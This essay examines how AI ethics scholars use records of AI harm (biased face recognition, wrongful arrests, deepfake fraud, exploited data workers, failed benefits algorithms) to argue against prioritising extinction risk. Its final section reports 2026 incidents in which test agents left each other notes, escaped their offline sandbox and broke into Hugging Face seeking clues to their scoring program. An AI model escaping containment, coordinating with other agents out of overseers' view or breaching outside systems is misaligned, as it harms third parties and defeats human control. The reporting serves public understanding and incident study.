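# How AI ethics scholars use records of AI harm to argue against a focus on extinction risk

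## The 2023 pause letter and the harms its critics pointed to

AI ethics is the study of how artificial intelligence affects people and who should answer for those effects. Several scholars in the field, including the computer scientists Timnit Gebru and Deborah Raji and the linguist Emily Bender, hold that criticism of AI should rest on harms already documented, such as biased software, police surveillance, fraud, and badly paid and sometimes traumatic work. They argue against researchers and campaigners who prioritize existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Many such scenarios involve loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes.

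The ethicists' position combines three claims that are easier to judge separately. The first is that the record of harm shows products failing the people on whom companies and governments use them. The second is that the record does not support the fear of losing control of AI. The third is that this fear draws attention and policy away from present harms, meaning harms that AI systems, or the people who build and deploy them, are already causing. Not every scholar makes all three claims, and Raji was not involved in the March 2023 statement in which Gebru and Bender made their best-known case.

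Much of the evidence consists of AI incidents, publicly reported events in which an AI or automated system caused or nearly caused harm. Researchers and volunteers collect them, mostly from the press, in public catalogues called incident repositories, such as AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database. The scholars also cite court cases, audits and workers' testimony, so their evidence is broader than any repository.

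### The letter and the paper it cited

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, for at least six months. The letter was dated 22 March and published on the 28th. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree to one quickly. Labs and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols that made advanced systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue. By 5 May the institute had counted 27,565 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

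The signatories expressed their fears as four questions. Two were about a flood of machine-made propaganda and the automation of jobs, both of which were already beginning. The other two were about "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" and the loss of control of civilisation. The signatories also called for a list of policies, most of them fairly ordinary: new regulators, tracking of large computing resources, watermarks for synthetic media, auditing and certification, liability for harm that AI causes, and public money for safety research.

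The letter's first sentence caused the trouble. In it, the signatories wrote that AI systems with human-competitive intelligence can pose profound risks, "as shown by extensive research". The footnote listing that research began with *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) by Bender, Gebru and colleagues, followed immediately by Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

The pause letter's citation of "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" was an odd choice, because the paper is about the harms of making language models ever larger. Bender and colleagues argue that training uses a great deal of energy, and that companies rarely build the models for the people climate change hits first. They also argue that text gathered from the web overrepresents the views of those who already dominate it, and that so large a collection can't be documented after the fact. Their best-known point, which gives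 the paper its title, is that a language model strings together sequences of words according to probability, "without any reference to meaning". Readers supply the meaning themselves and trust text for which nobody is accountable. One of their examples is a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after translation software turned "good morning" in his Facebook post into "hurt them" in English and "attack them" in Hebrew.

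People dispute how far the point about meaning holds for the much stronger models that came later, but the man was arrested regardless. The argument also holds even if no machine has human-competitive intelligence, because the harm comes from people mistaking fluent software for such a machine.

### The reply from the paper's authors

On 31 March 2023 the paper's four listed authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, published a reply to the pause letter through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023). They call themselves the "listed" authors because the paper had seven authors, some of whom had to remove their names at their employer's demand. Gebru and Mitchell had led Google's ethical AI team together until a dispute over the paper ended with both of them out of the company. Two weeks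 before the reply, DAIR had marked the paper's anniversary with an event, *Stochastic Parrots Day*, and announced that many of the harms the paper warned of had since occurred.

The four complain that the signatories addressed none of the harm AI systems were already doing, and they name three kinds. Companies exploit workers and take data on a massive scale to make products that profit a handful of firms. The explosive spread of synthetic media reproduces systems of oppression and endangers what people can know. Power is being concentrated in few hands, which deepens social inequality. "None" is slightly overstated, since one of the letter's four questions is about propaganda and the letter also states that decisions on these questions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". But the complaint is accurate about exploited workers and taken data, which the letter doesn't mention.

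The four write, "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders." They object to the phrase "powerful digital minds" because, they argue, such language makes people imagine a sentient being behind the text, so people trust what ChatGPT produces and then treat the software as the thing that acted. On this view, a company gains twice from talk of dangerous machine minds. Its product sounds more capable than it is, and people blame the machine rather than the firm for what the product does.

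Gebru and her three colleagues attribute the institute's focus to longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. They call longtermism a dangerous ideology that ignores actual harm, and they link the institute to a vision in which people become enhanced posthumans, colonise space and create trillions of digital people. Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* reported that critics trace the philosophy back to the eugenics movement. The letter mentions eugenics in a footnote on technologies that society has paused because of their "potentially catastrophic effects". The four object to the word "potentially", saying that eugenics has hurt people since the nineteenth century and still does.

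This is how opponents describe longtermism. Longtermism is defined as a ranking of priorities, and a longtermist can accept that people are suffering now. Still, someone who weighs trillions of future lives against the living can easily end up neglecting the living, as the critics fear. People can also worry about extinction without being longtermists. If they think AI might kill everyone within a few decades, concern for people already alive is reason enough.

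Gebru and colleagues accept several of the letter's recommendations, such as provenance and watermarking to help people tell real media from synthetic, and note that they had proposed them in 2021. They object that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadow these proposals. Fox Business used the word "fearmongering" in the headline of *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*.

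The letter's critics call instead for "regulation that enforces transparency", in a passage that Coldewey (2023) reprinted in the TechCrunch article *Ethicists fire back at ‘AI Pause’ letter*. They say people should always be able to tell when they are looking at synthetic media. They also want organisations to have to document and disclose their training data and model architectures, and companies that build generative systems to be accountable for what those systems produce.

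Some of these proposals, including liability and auditing, also appear in the letter. But the institute's pause would have bound only the few firms able to train something stronger than GPT-4, and would not have affected products already on the market. The rules in the reply would apply to any generative system that a company builds or deploys, however weak. Mitchell complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that nobody could tell what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. The institute answered that the total computation used in a training run is a good proxy for power.

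The two sides also disagree about who should make decisions about AI. Gebru and colleagues agree that unelected tech leaders should not, but they would not leave the decisions to academics with close financial ties to Silicon Valley either. They want a say for migrants who face "digital border walls", workers left with post-traumatic stress by filtering model outputs, artists whose work companies have taken, and gig workers who struggle to pay their bills. They reject the letter's talk of giving society time to "adapt" to AI. They see the race to build bigger systems as a series of decisions that firms make for profit and that regulation can change.

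### Four documented cases

The reply is short and names almost no specific cases. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna of DAIR later gave a fuller list in Scientific American: wrongful arrests, expanding surveillance, defamation, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care, and wage theft through software that manages workers. Other people established the cases behind such lists, in quite different ways.

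The classic evidence of bias is an audit that Gebru carried out with the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini. In *Gender Shades* (2018), they tested three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They assembled 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries and labelled each by gender and skin type. The programs' overall accuracy looked respectable, and the gap appeared only when they split the results by group. Error rates were at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men but ranged from 20.8% to 34.7% for darker-skinned women, depending on the company. When Raji and Buolamwini retested the three companies' programs a year later, all had much lower error rates for darker-skinned women, which suggests that publishing such figures can prompt a company to act.

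Audits measure disparities but don't name victims. One named victim of a face recognition error is Robert Williams, a Black man from a Detroit suburb. In 2018 a thief took five watches, worth about $3,800, from a Detroit shop. Investigators ran a blurry still from the security video through face recognition software, which returned Williams's old driving licence photograph. A security contractor who had seen only the video then picked him out of a set of photographs. In January 2020 police arrested him in front of his wife and two young daughters and held him for about 30 hours. The *New York Times* reporter Kashmir Hill made the case public that June, and the American Civil Liberties Union took it to court. In 2024 Detroit settled for $300,000 and agreed that its police would no longer arrest anyone based on a face match alone.

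The software was wrong, but Williams spent a night in a cell only after several people treated a lead as proof, which fits the ethicists' view of where responsibility lies. His is not the only such arrest. Writing about the 2023 reply, Coldewey mentioned another innocent man, whom police had pursued with help from the face search company Clearview AI.

In a fraud case from early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup received a message about a confidential transaction, apparently from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain. The employee suspected a scam but was convinced by a video call with what looked and sounded like the officer and several colleagues, all of whom were fake. The employee made 15 transfers, totaling about HK$200 million (US$25 million), before checking with head office. Hong Kong police described the fraud in February without naming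 the firm. Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim and that the criminals had used fake voices and images.

The technology in this case did what the people using it wanted, so the fraud does not fit well with the claim that the record is one of products failing. That claim rests mainly on Raji and her co-authors' finding that many deployed products do not work. The fraud fits much better with the 2023 reply, which treats synthetic media as a harm in their own right.

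DAIR has done more of its own work on labour than on any other harm. Its index of the real harms of AI has separate entries for the exploited workers behind AI systems and for the surveillance of workers on the job. The best-documented case became public in January 2023, two months before the pause letter, when Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* that OpenAI had used workers in Kenya, through the outsourcing firm Sama, to label passages describing child abuse, torture and murder. OpenAI needed the labels to train a filter that would keep such material out of ChatGPT. The workers took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour. Perrigo had internal documents, including payslips, and interviewed four of the workers, all of whom said the work had scarred them mentally. The Australian Human Rights Commission called it disturbing how little help they had received to cope.

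Such low pay was not limited to one contract. In Noema's *The Exploited Labor Behind Artificial Intelligence*, Adrienne Williams, Milagros Miceli and Gebru had already reported pay as low as $1.46 an hour after tax. They also complained that labour exploitation is not central even to debates about AI ethics. Miceli went on to lead the Data Workers' Inquiry, a DAIR-supported project in which data workers investigate their own workplaces. Since 2024 it has published their findings as essays, films and comics. Such testimony is good evidence of what the work is like and how it affects people, but it cannot show how common the worst conditions are, because the workers were not chosen as a representative sample.

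### What the signatories said they meant

Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, told Reuters that short-term and long-term risks should both be taken seriously. He added that Musk, whose foundation is a major donor to the institute, did not help draft the letter. About the disputed footnote, he said, "If we cite someone, it just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence."

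This defence of citing *Stochastic Parrots* fails because the sentence in question is about systems with human-competitive intelligence, a description that Bender and her co-authors reject. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist whose paper was cited in the same footnote, had a similar objection. She studies how present-day AI could worsen existential threats such as climate change and nuclear war, and she told Reuters that AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence" to do so. The usual division into two camps leaves out her position. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, also cited in the footnote, stood by the letter and thought it sensible to plan for unlikely events with devastating consequences.

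The institute had a better answer on present harms. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), published on the same day as DAIR's reply, lists discrimination, misinformation, the concentration of economic power, damage to labour, weaponisation and environmental degradation as harms that AI systems "of any capacity" create. It says that the institute has supported the European Union's AI Act and other measures against these harms, and that the two sets of problems are "not mutually exclusive". The charge that the institute ignores present harm is therefore too sweeping, although the list appears in the FAQ and not in the letter that people signed.

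Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked early signatories why they had signed the letter. They wrote to 143, heard from 37 and interviewed 21 of those, and summarised the study in *Communications of the ACM*. Many signatories neither expected a pause nor wanted one, and many were not mainly worried about existential risk. According to the fuller version, *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), the computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" of what he had signed, and Ricardo Baeza-Yates, another computer scientist, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. They shared an alarm at how quickly companies were releasing systems that nobody fully understood.

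The signatories said they were worried about misinformation, people's attachment to chatbots, lost jobs and the power of large technology companies. Some also mentioned the abusive conditions in which workers label training data. Many of these concerns resembled those in the DAIR statement. However, the sample was small and skewed. Only about a quarter of those contacted answered, and the researchers were especially persistent in writing to people at MIT. The study also began as a course paper. It is good evidence that people could sign the letter without fearing extinction, but it does not give a reliable estimate of how many did.

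It also doesn't answer the critics' main complaint, since Gebru and colleagues were objecting to what the public would read, and readers saw the text and the famous names under it. Some of those interviewed had signed in the hope that the letter would correct the public picture of AI, which they felt showed it either as a threat to human existence or as a miraculous solution to everything.

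## What Raji and her co-authors found in an incident repository

Nine months before the pause letter, *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argued that AI's promoters and many of its critics take for granted that deployed AI systems work. Raji and her co-authors call this the functionality assumption, and they think it is false in a great many cases. In their view, debating whether a product's benefits justify its drawbacks makes sense only if the product works, and one that doesn't work "does not deserve its spot on the market".

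Companies predictably overstate what their products can do, but Raji and colleagues are more troubled by the critics who believe them. They borrow the term "criti-hype" from the technology scholar Lee Vinsel, who uses it for criticism that accepts and spreads inflated claims about a technology. Vinsel's example is disinformation researchers who repeated companies' own claims that recommendation algorithms can steer what people buy and how they vote. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica was notorious for that sort of targeting, but its product was "barely better than chance" at giving people the right personality scores.

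Raji and colleagues criticize their own field just as harshly. Fairness researchers often ask how much accuracy a model must lose to treat groups equally, which assumes that the unadjusted model was accurate. Auditors of hiring software check the four-fifths rule, under which a protected group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the best-treated group's, but they rarely check whether the software picks good employees. Research on explaining AI decisions has a similar problem, because telling rejected applicants how to improve their chances is useful only if the model's judgments are meaningful. Raji and colleagues also briefly call the fear of losing control of AI premature, because it assumes that the systems work.

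One of their examples was the worry that malicious people would flood the internet with realistic machine-made content. They thought this worry relied on hype, although they granted that the threat was credible. Convincing fakes have since become routine, as the Arup fraud showed, so critics who assumed in 2022 that the technology would work were right. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, recalls that the *Guardian* used analysis from the AI Incident Database, which McGregor founded, to report that deepfake fraud had reached "industrial scale".

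### From 800 cases to four groups of failure

Raji and her co-authors found functionality hard to define. They considered defining it as fitness for the intended use, but some intended uses are impossible. A product can meet its seller's specification and still be useless if the seller specified too little. A definition based on "meeting stakeholder expectations" would be so broad that it covered most of AI ethics. So they catalogued the ways products fail instead.

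Raji and her co-authors started from the AIAAIC repository, a spreadsheet of over 800 cases crowdsourced from journalism professionals. They kept cases in which the technology was claimed to be AI, machine learning or data-driven and the reported harm came from a failure of the technology. They focused on faults in the technology itself, rather than outside faults that caused harm through it. That left 283 cases from 2012 to 2021. The researchers divided up the cases and tagged each with what had failed or what had caused the failure. Between rounds of tagging, they met to update, merge and group the tags, until they had ten subtypes in four groups. They then chose well-known cases from the press and the academic literature to illustrate them.

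| Group | Subtype | An example from the paper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Impossible tasks | Conceptually impossible | Inferring "criminality" from a person's face |
| | Practically impossible | Predicting crime from incomplete and biased police data |
| Engineering failures | Design | Voice recognition that accused most of a country's test-takers of cheating |
| | Implementation | A benefits formula that Idaho built on corrupt data |
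| | Missing safety features | A smoke and carbon monoxide alarm that a stray wave of the hand could switch off |
| Post-deployment failures | Robustness | A search engine that answered a question about seizures with a list of what not to do |
| | Adversarial attacks | Printed masks that fool face recognition |
| | Unanticipated interactions | Las Vegas police running face searches on unsuitable photographs |
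| Communication failures | Falsified or overstated capabilities | "AI" bookkeeping that human accountants mostly did by hand |
| | Misrepresented capabilities | Face recognition that Amazon sold to police with too lax a default setting |

The groups call for different remedies. Better engineering cannot fix an impossible task. Predictive policing needs accurate data on when and where crimes happen, which nobody will ever have because victims report crimes unevenly and police find more crime where they patrol more. Communication failures can involve software that works reasonably well for some other purpose. When the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran Amazon's Rekognition on members of Congress at its default setting, the program falsely matched 28 of them to mugshots. Amazon replied that police should require 95% or 99% confidence, but it had promoted the service with thresholds of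 80% or 85% and put the advice to raise them only in manuals that its customers did not read.

Raji and colleagues don't report how many of the 283 cases belong to each group, so the taxonomy lists ways to fail without showing which are common.

### Michigan, Britain and Idaho

The paper opens with MIDAS, an algorithm that Michigan used to find fraud among people claiming unemployment benefits. It falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases. One of the accused, Brian Russell, had two young children and had to file for bankruptcy. The state took two years to clear him. Raji and colleagues do not diagnose what was wrong inside the software, but it clearly failed at its job, since it accused thousands of honest people of fraud.

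The British case began in 2014, when the BBC programme *Panorama* found that international students were paying or persuading others to sit English exams for them. The testing company, ETS, then used voice recognition to look for stand-ins. It classed 58% of 58,459 tests as "invalid" and 39% as "questionable", and did not flag the remaining 3%. The Home Office started cancelling the visas of people with "invalid" tests, although it had nobody able to check the results and at first sought no expert opinion. Experts' later estimates of the error rate ranged from 1% to 30%. If that rate is the share of "invalid" verdicts that were wrong, there were between about 340 and 10,000 false accusations. Of 12,500 people who appealed their immigration decisions, 3,600 won, only a fraction of them by disproving the cheating allegation.

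One failure was in Idaho, which set out in 2011 to build a formula for how much Medicaid help each person with a developmental or intellectual disability could get. Some people's allowances fell sharply, and when the ACLU of Idaho asked how the state had calculated them, officials said the method was a trade secret. A class action forced the state to disclose the formula. Its builders had wanted to predict future needs from past records but had thrown out two-thirds of those records because of data entry errors and figures that made no sense. The people who reviewed appeals could not correct the results because they thought they lacked the authority and expertise to question them.

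Officials caused much of the harm in the British and Idaho cases, as they did in the arrest of Robert Williams, which Raji and colleagues also count as a failure of functionality. Their filter was meant to isolate faults in the technology, yet they treat the lack of a working appeals process as a missing safety feature. This is a very broad definition of a broken product, since the fault could equally be the Home Office's. The distinction hardly matters to someone who has lost a visa, and the definition makes sense if the product is the whole decision system that a government buys and runs.

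The cases also provide little evidence about the most capable AI. All of them predate ChatGPT, and Raji and colleagues acknowledge that some of the benefits systems they discuss don't use machine learning. But a better model would not have corrected a formula's corrupt inputs or provided an effective appeal, and an agency can make the same mistakes with a much more capable system.

### Why a broken product helps the victim in court

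Two of the four co-authors are Aaron Horowitz of the ACLU and the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, and much of the paper is a legal argument. "Where AI doesn't work, suddenly regulatory authority is easy to find," the co-authors write. Courts already hear complaints that a product does not do what its seller promised, while claims about discrimination and due process raise difficult questions and often lead to calls for new laws.

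Raji and her co-authors go through four bodies of American law. Under consumer protection law, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a misleading claim without proving that the seller meant to mislead or that anyone was misled. It can also stop unfair practices that cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid. Product liability law lets people injured by a product sue its manufacturer or seller even if they never bought or used it, which matters here because the customer is often an agency or a landlord and the victim is someone else. Warranty law chiefly protects buyers, and compensation rarely exceeds the value of the sale. Fraud requires a knowing or intentional lie, which is hard to prove. Discrimination cases also get easier, because a tool that puts one group at a disadvantage must at least predict what it claims to predict before a court considers any other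 defence.

Product liability was the weak point because, as Raji and colleagues admitted, "defective software has never led to a products liability verdict". Apart from a passing remark in one appeal, no court had ruled that software was a "product". Judges tended to treat losses from software as purely economic and a matter for contract law. It was also unclear how much testing a company owed the public, since no amount of testing can guarantee code without bugs. Raji and colleagues answered this last difficulty well by pointing out that the failures in their paper are not obscure bugs, and that a system that cannot do its basic job should never have gone on sale.

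### Product liability since 2022

The European Union has settled the first question by statute. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) lists stand-alone software, software as a service and AI systems among the products covered. Software and AI developers will face strict liability, as manufacturers of physical goods do, so a claimant must prove a defect and the damage it caused but not carelessness (Product Law Perspective, 2026). The injured person still bears the burden of proof, but the European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive* describes that burden as lighter than before, and liability can last 25 years where symptoms emerge slowly.

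American courts are deciding case by case when to treat a chatbot app as a product. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida allowed a mother to sue the chatbot company Character Technologies over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. According to the law firm Winston & Strawn, the court treated the app as a product so long as the alleged defect was in its design and not in the ideas its characters express. The parties settled, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

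Twelve lawsuits against OpenAI, now coordinated in San Francisco, allege that ChatGPT endorsed suicidal thoughts and reinforced delusions. OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT is a product and calls it a "software based service" in its filings, according to the National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). The distinction could decide the California cases, but it wouldn't help OpenAI under the European directive, which covers software supplied as a service.

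A Miami jury has come closest to the missing verdict. In August 2025 it found Tesla 33% responsible for a crash in which a driver using the company's Autopilot system bent down to look for a phone and hit two people beside a parked car, killing one. Fortune (2025) reported that the jury blamed the driver most but also held Tesla responsible for faulty technology. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that a judge upheld the award of about $243 million in February 2026. Tesla's appeal is pending, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) has asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict as an expansion of product liability law. But the software was part of a car, and Raji and colleagues had said that software inside a physical product would probably pose no problem.

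In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design or operation of their platforms and awarded a young user $6 million. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* points out that the plaintiff won on negligence and that the court was unwilling to extend product liability to social media, though many people took the verdict for a product liability victory. None of these cases has yet produced a product liability verdict against stand-alone software.

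The law has therefore moved in the direction Raji and colleagues hoped for, but mostly for other victims. The American suits are about deaths, physical injuries and psychological harm. People in Michigan, Britain and Idaho lost money, visas and care, and the old objection to purely economic losses could still block claims like theirs. The ChatGPT suits also fit the paper's argument poorly, because one of the main allegations is "sycophantic design", meaning that the system pleased its users too much, and a product can do that while working as its maker intended.

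### What incident repositories can count

Raji and colleagues give plenty of examples of failure, which are enough to refute the assumption that deployed AI works. But they also write that deployed systems "often do not work", and their method cannot support the word "often". They selected cases because the technology had failed, and no repository records the days on which a system did its job. The 283 cases they kept out of 800 don't give a failure rate either. They excluded the others because the technology did not claim to be AI or because the harm had some other cause, and the paper doesn't say how many cases they excluded for each reason.

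*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough indication of how much of the record consists of product failures. It covers 1,901 incidents involving companies that file reports with the US securities regulator. Following Raji and colleagues, it groups errors, unreliable performance and security weaknesses as "system failures", which make up 796 of the incidents, or 42%. Five firms, Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft, account for 76% of the sample.

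A count of incidents can't show whether AI is becoming more dangerous, either. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out that the count depends on how readily people report harm, how widely they use AI, and how often each use does harm. Their example is Americans who talk to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from two in 2024 to twelve in 2025. Over the same period, the researchers estimate, such conversations tripled from about 4 million to 12 million, while those in which the chatbot responded badly rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The share that went wrong therefore fell from about 60% to 33%. These are loose estimates that apply OpenAI's figures to every chatbot, and the researchers' own model gives only a 59% chance that harm per conversation fell while use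 grew. Still, the example shows that a repository's count can fall far short of the number of people affected.

The repositories have grown a great deal since Raji and colleagues used one. AIAAIC held 1,009 incidents and 411 broader "issues" in September 2024, according to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025). By 2026 the AI Incident Database had 1,460 incidents. A newer monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) had 9,218, plus 5,312 hazards that had not yet done harm. Allmendinger and colleagues screened the OECD's reports, merged duplicates across all three repositories, and counted 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026, 6,129 of them from the OECD alone.

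The repositories differ in size partly because of how they are compiled. Volunteers send news articles to the AI Incident Database, and editors review them. Mengesha and colleagues found that 123 named contributors had made 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions, so what a small group reads affects what the database contains. The OECD's monitor uses language models to sort clusters of news stories automatically. It groups articles within a four-day window, so a story that returns to the news a month later can become a second incident.

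Both methods depend on the press. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) describe the AI Incident Database as an incomplete and unrepresentative set of AI harms, because reporters favour surprising and controversial stories and almost all the submitted articles are in English. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) reports that 46.9% of incidents in AIAAIC came from the United States and 5.9% from China.

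Mengesha and colleagues describe several steps at which a harm can be lost before it enters a repository. Someone has to notice the harm, connect it to AI, record it and tell a person who will publish it. The people who run the repository then have to find the report and judge it to be within scope. A chatbot's shocking reply to an American user easily reaches a repository, but a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English may never do so. No single victim can afford to pursue the case, and the lender may replace the model before anyone sees the pattern.

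Data workers' low pay is a harm of this second kind, because it doesn't happen on a particular date. AIAAIC covers such harms better than the other repositories do, since it also records issues and includes matters such as lost jobs and environmental damage. But the repositories are weakest on the labour conditions that DAIR has studied most, so the ethicists have good reason to rely on workers' testimony as well.

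Companies could fill many of the gaps, but they rarely do. Of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched to company filings, the firms responsible had reported 33. McGregor blames the threat of lawsuits. Engineers need a frank internal account of what went wrong to prevent a repeat, but a plaintiff's lawyer could use the same account against the company. The product liability that Raji and colleagues recommend may therefore make companies more careful about their products but less willing to write down how those products fail. McGregor advises company lawyers to turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to the firm's liability. This could make products safer but would not improve the public record.

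## Whether past incidents count against a future catastrophe

In 2022, Raji and colleagues came close to concluding that nobody will ever lose control of technology that fails as badly as Idaho's benefits formula. They called the fear of an agent so intelligent that people lose control of it "extremely premature", and grouped it with what Vinsel calls "wishful worries", fears that can come true only once a technology works, or works too well. If the danger of AI is that it will work too well, they wrote, "it is a necessary precondition that it works at all". In their view, people who worry about badly chosen goals presume that the industry can already get AI systems to carry out any clearly stated objective, but their cases showed that it could not.

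In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and Hanna describe the evidence for the scenarios that AI "Doomers" warn of as thin, and add that they would "say even nonexistent". They stood by this in September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026) quoted the sentence again for readers alarmed by the news.

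Readers can easily conclude from a long list of mundane failures that because no catastrophe has happened, none will. That inference therefore needs testing too, even though none of these scholars makes it outright.

### Capable and faulty at once

Saying that a system "works" can mean that it can do difficult tasks or that it does what its developers and users intended. Michigan's fraud detector did neither. A very capable system can still be misaligned, meaning that it pursues something other than what its developers or users intended. The security expert Bruce Schneier calls this "genie behavior" in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (Schneier on Security, 2026). He compares it to the story of King Midas, who got the golden touch he had asked for and turned his daughter to gold.

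Raji and her co-authors are right that a system has to be capable before misalignment can do much damage. Idaho's formula, for example, could not have broken into computers. But they are only partly right about what people worried about extinction assume. Some scenarios do involve a machine that flawlessly carries out a badly chosen goal. In others, developers can't reliably give a system any particular goal. People who fear those scenarios have no reason to be reassured when the industry's products don't do what their makers intended.

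The 2022 argument was strongest as a point about capability, and AI systems have since become much more capable. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025 to measure how often AI agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent scored 2.5% at the time. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2.

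Bender's encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a general reason to distrust such figures. Bender argues that claims about "capabilities" extrapolate from finite sets of test items, and that nobody has supported them with a theory of how the system gets its answers. A program that repeatedly outputs likely next words may only look as if it reasons. The index is also a finite set, so the objection applies to it. But whether the software reasons matters little to a client who receives usable work, or to a company whose servers it has entered. The failure rate of nearly 60% isn't very reassuring either, because an intruder who can try thousands of times needs to succeed only once.

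### How much a clean record can rule out

Little follows from the absence of a catastrophe so far. Suppose a repository holds 800 incidents, roughly what AIAAIC held when Raji and her co-authors used it, and none was a catastrophe. Suppose also that the incidents were independent and each had the same chance, p, of becoming one. The chance that none of the 800 would become a catastrophe is (1 − p)^800. Setting this equal to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on p, which is about 3/800, or 0.375%, by the rule of three. If p were that high, the chance of at least one catastrophe in the next 800 incidents would be 1 − (1 − 3/800)^800, or about 95%.

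The 95% figure is a worst case, not a forecast. It assumes the highest rate of catastrophe that the record fails to exclude, and a rate of zero fits the record even better. Someone who began by treating every possible rate as equally likely would put the chance at about 50%, but that assumption is already quite pessimistic. However long a clean record is, it can't rule out a catastrophe over another stretch of the same length. With the 9,001 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues counted, the upper bound on the rate falls to about 1 in 3,000, but the worst case for the next 9,001 incidents is still 95%.

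Real incidents also violate both assumptions. Many share a cause, and future systems will differ from past ones, so there is no constant p to estimate. A record made up largely of incidents involving benefits formulas and face recognition is a poor guide to the risks from agents that can write and run their own code, which could be safer or more dangerous than past systems. Extinction is especially hard to assess from incident records because nobody would survive to report it.

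However, not knowing the rate is no reason to think it is high. The ethicists can reply that the burden of proof lies with those who predict catastrophe, since nobody can disprove every imagined disaster. In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist John Mueller (2026) gives them some historical support by recalling predictions that proved wrong. After the First World War, a British prime minister and many others expected the next war to wipe out European civilisation, and in 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau thought the world was moving "ineluctably" towards nuclear war.

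Mueller's examples are a good reason to distrust confident dates and percentages. They are weaker evidence that the dangers were unreal, because alarm may have helped prevent some of these disasters, and a list of past extinction predictions can only contain failures. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, distinguishes between two claims made by people who expect superintelligence soon, one about the direction of AI and another about its speed and scale. Showing that their timetable is wrong does not show that they are wrong about the direction.

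How much evidence people need when they warn of an AI catastrophe also depends on what they are asking for. A worldwide halt to AI training needs a strong case, but very little evidence is enough to justify checking that an AI agent told to hack something is not connected to the internet.

### The break-ins of 2026

That example refers to real incidents, which several AI companies disclosed in the summer of 2026. Their agents had entered outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Agents are programs that carry out long series of actions without a person directing each one.

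The largest case was at OpenAI, which was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. The test had 898 tasks, each requiring an agent to retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were running under reduced safeguards and were supposed to work alone and offline. Instead they left each other notes on an internal service, got online through it, and in July broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their notes.

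OpenAI let in three outside investigators, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control them. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, count about 1,200 agents that exchanged messages and about 700 that joined the attack. The agents already knew how to produce the hidden text by cheating. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to check how they got the text, and they went to Hugging Face mainly for clues about that program. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack could not have improved any score. One agent continued after writing that their actions were "arguably unauthorized".

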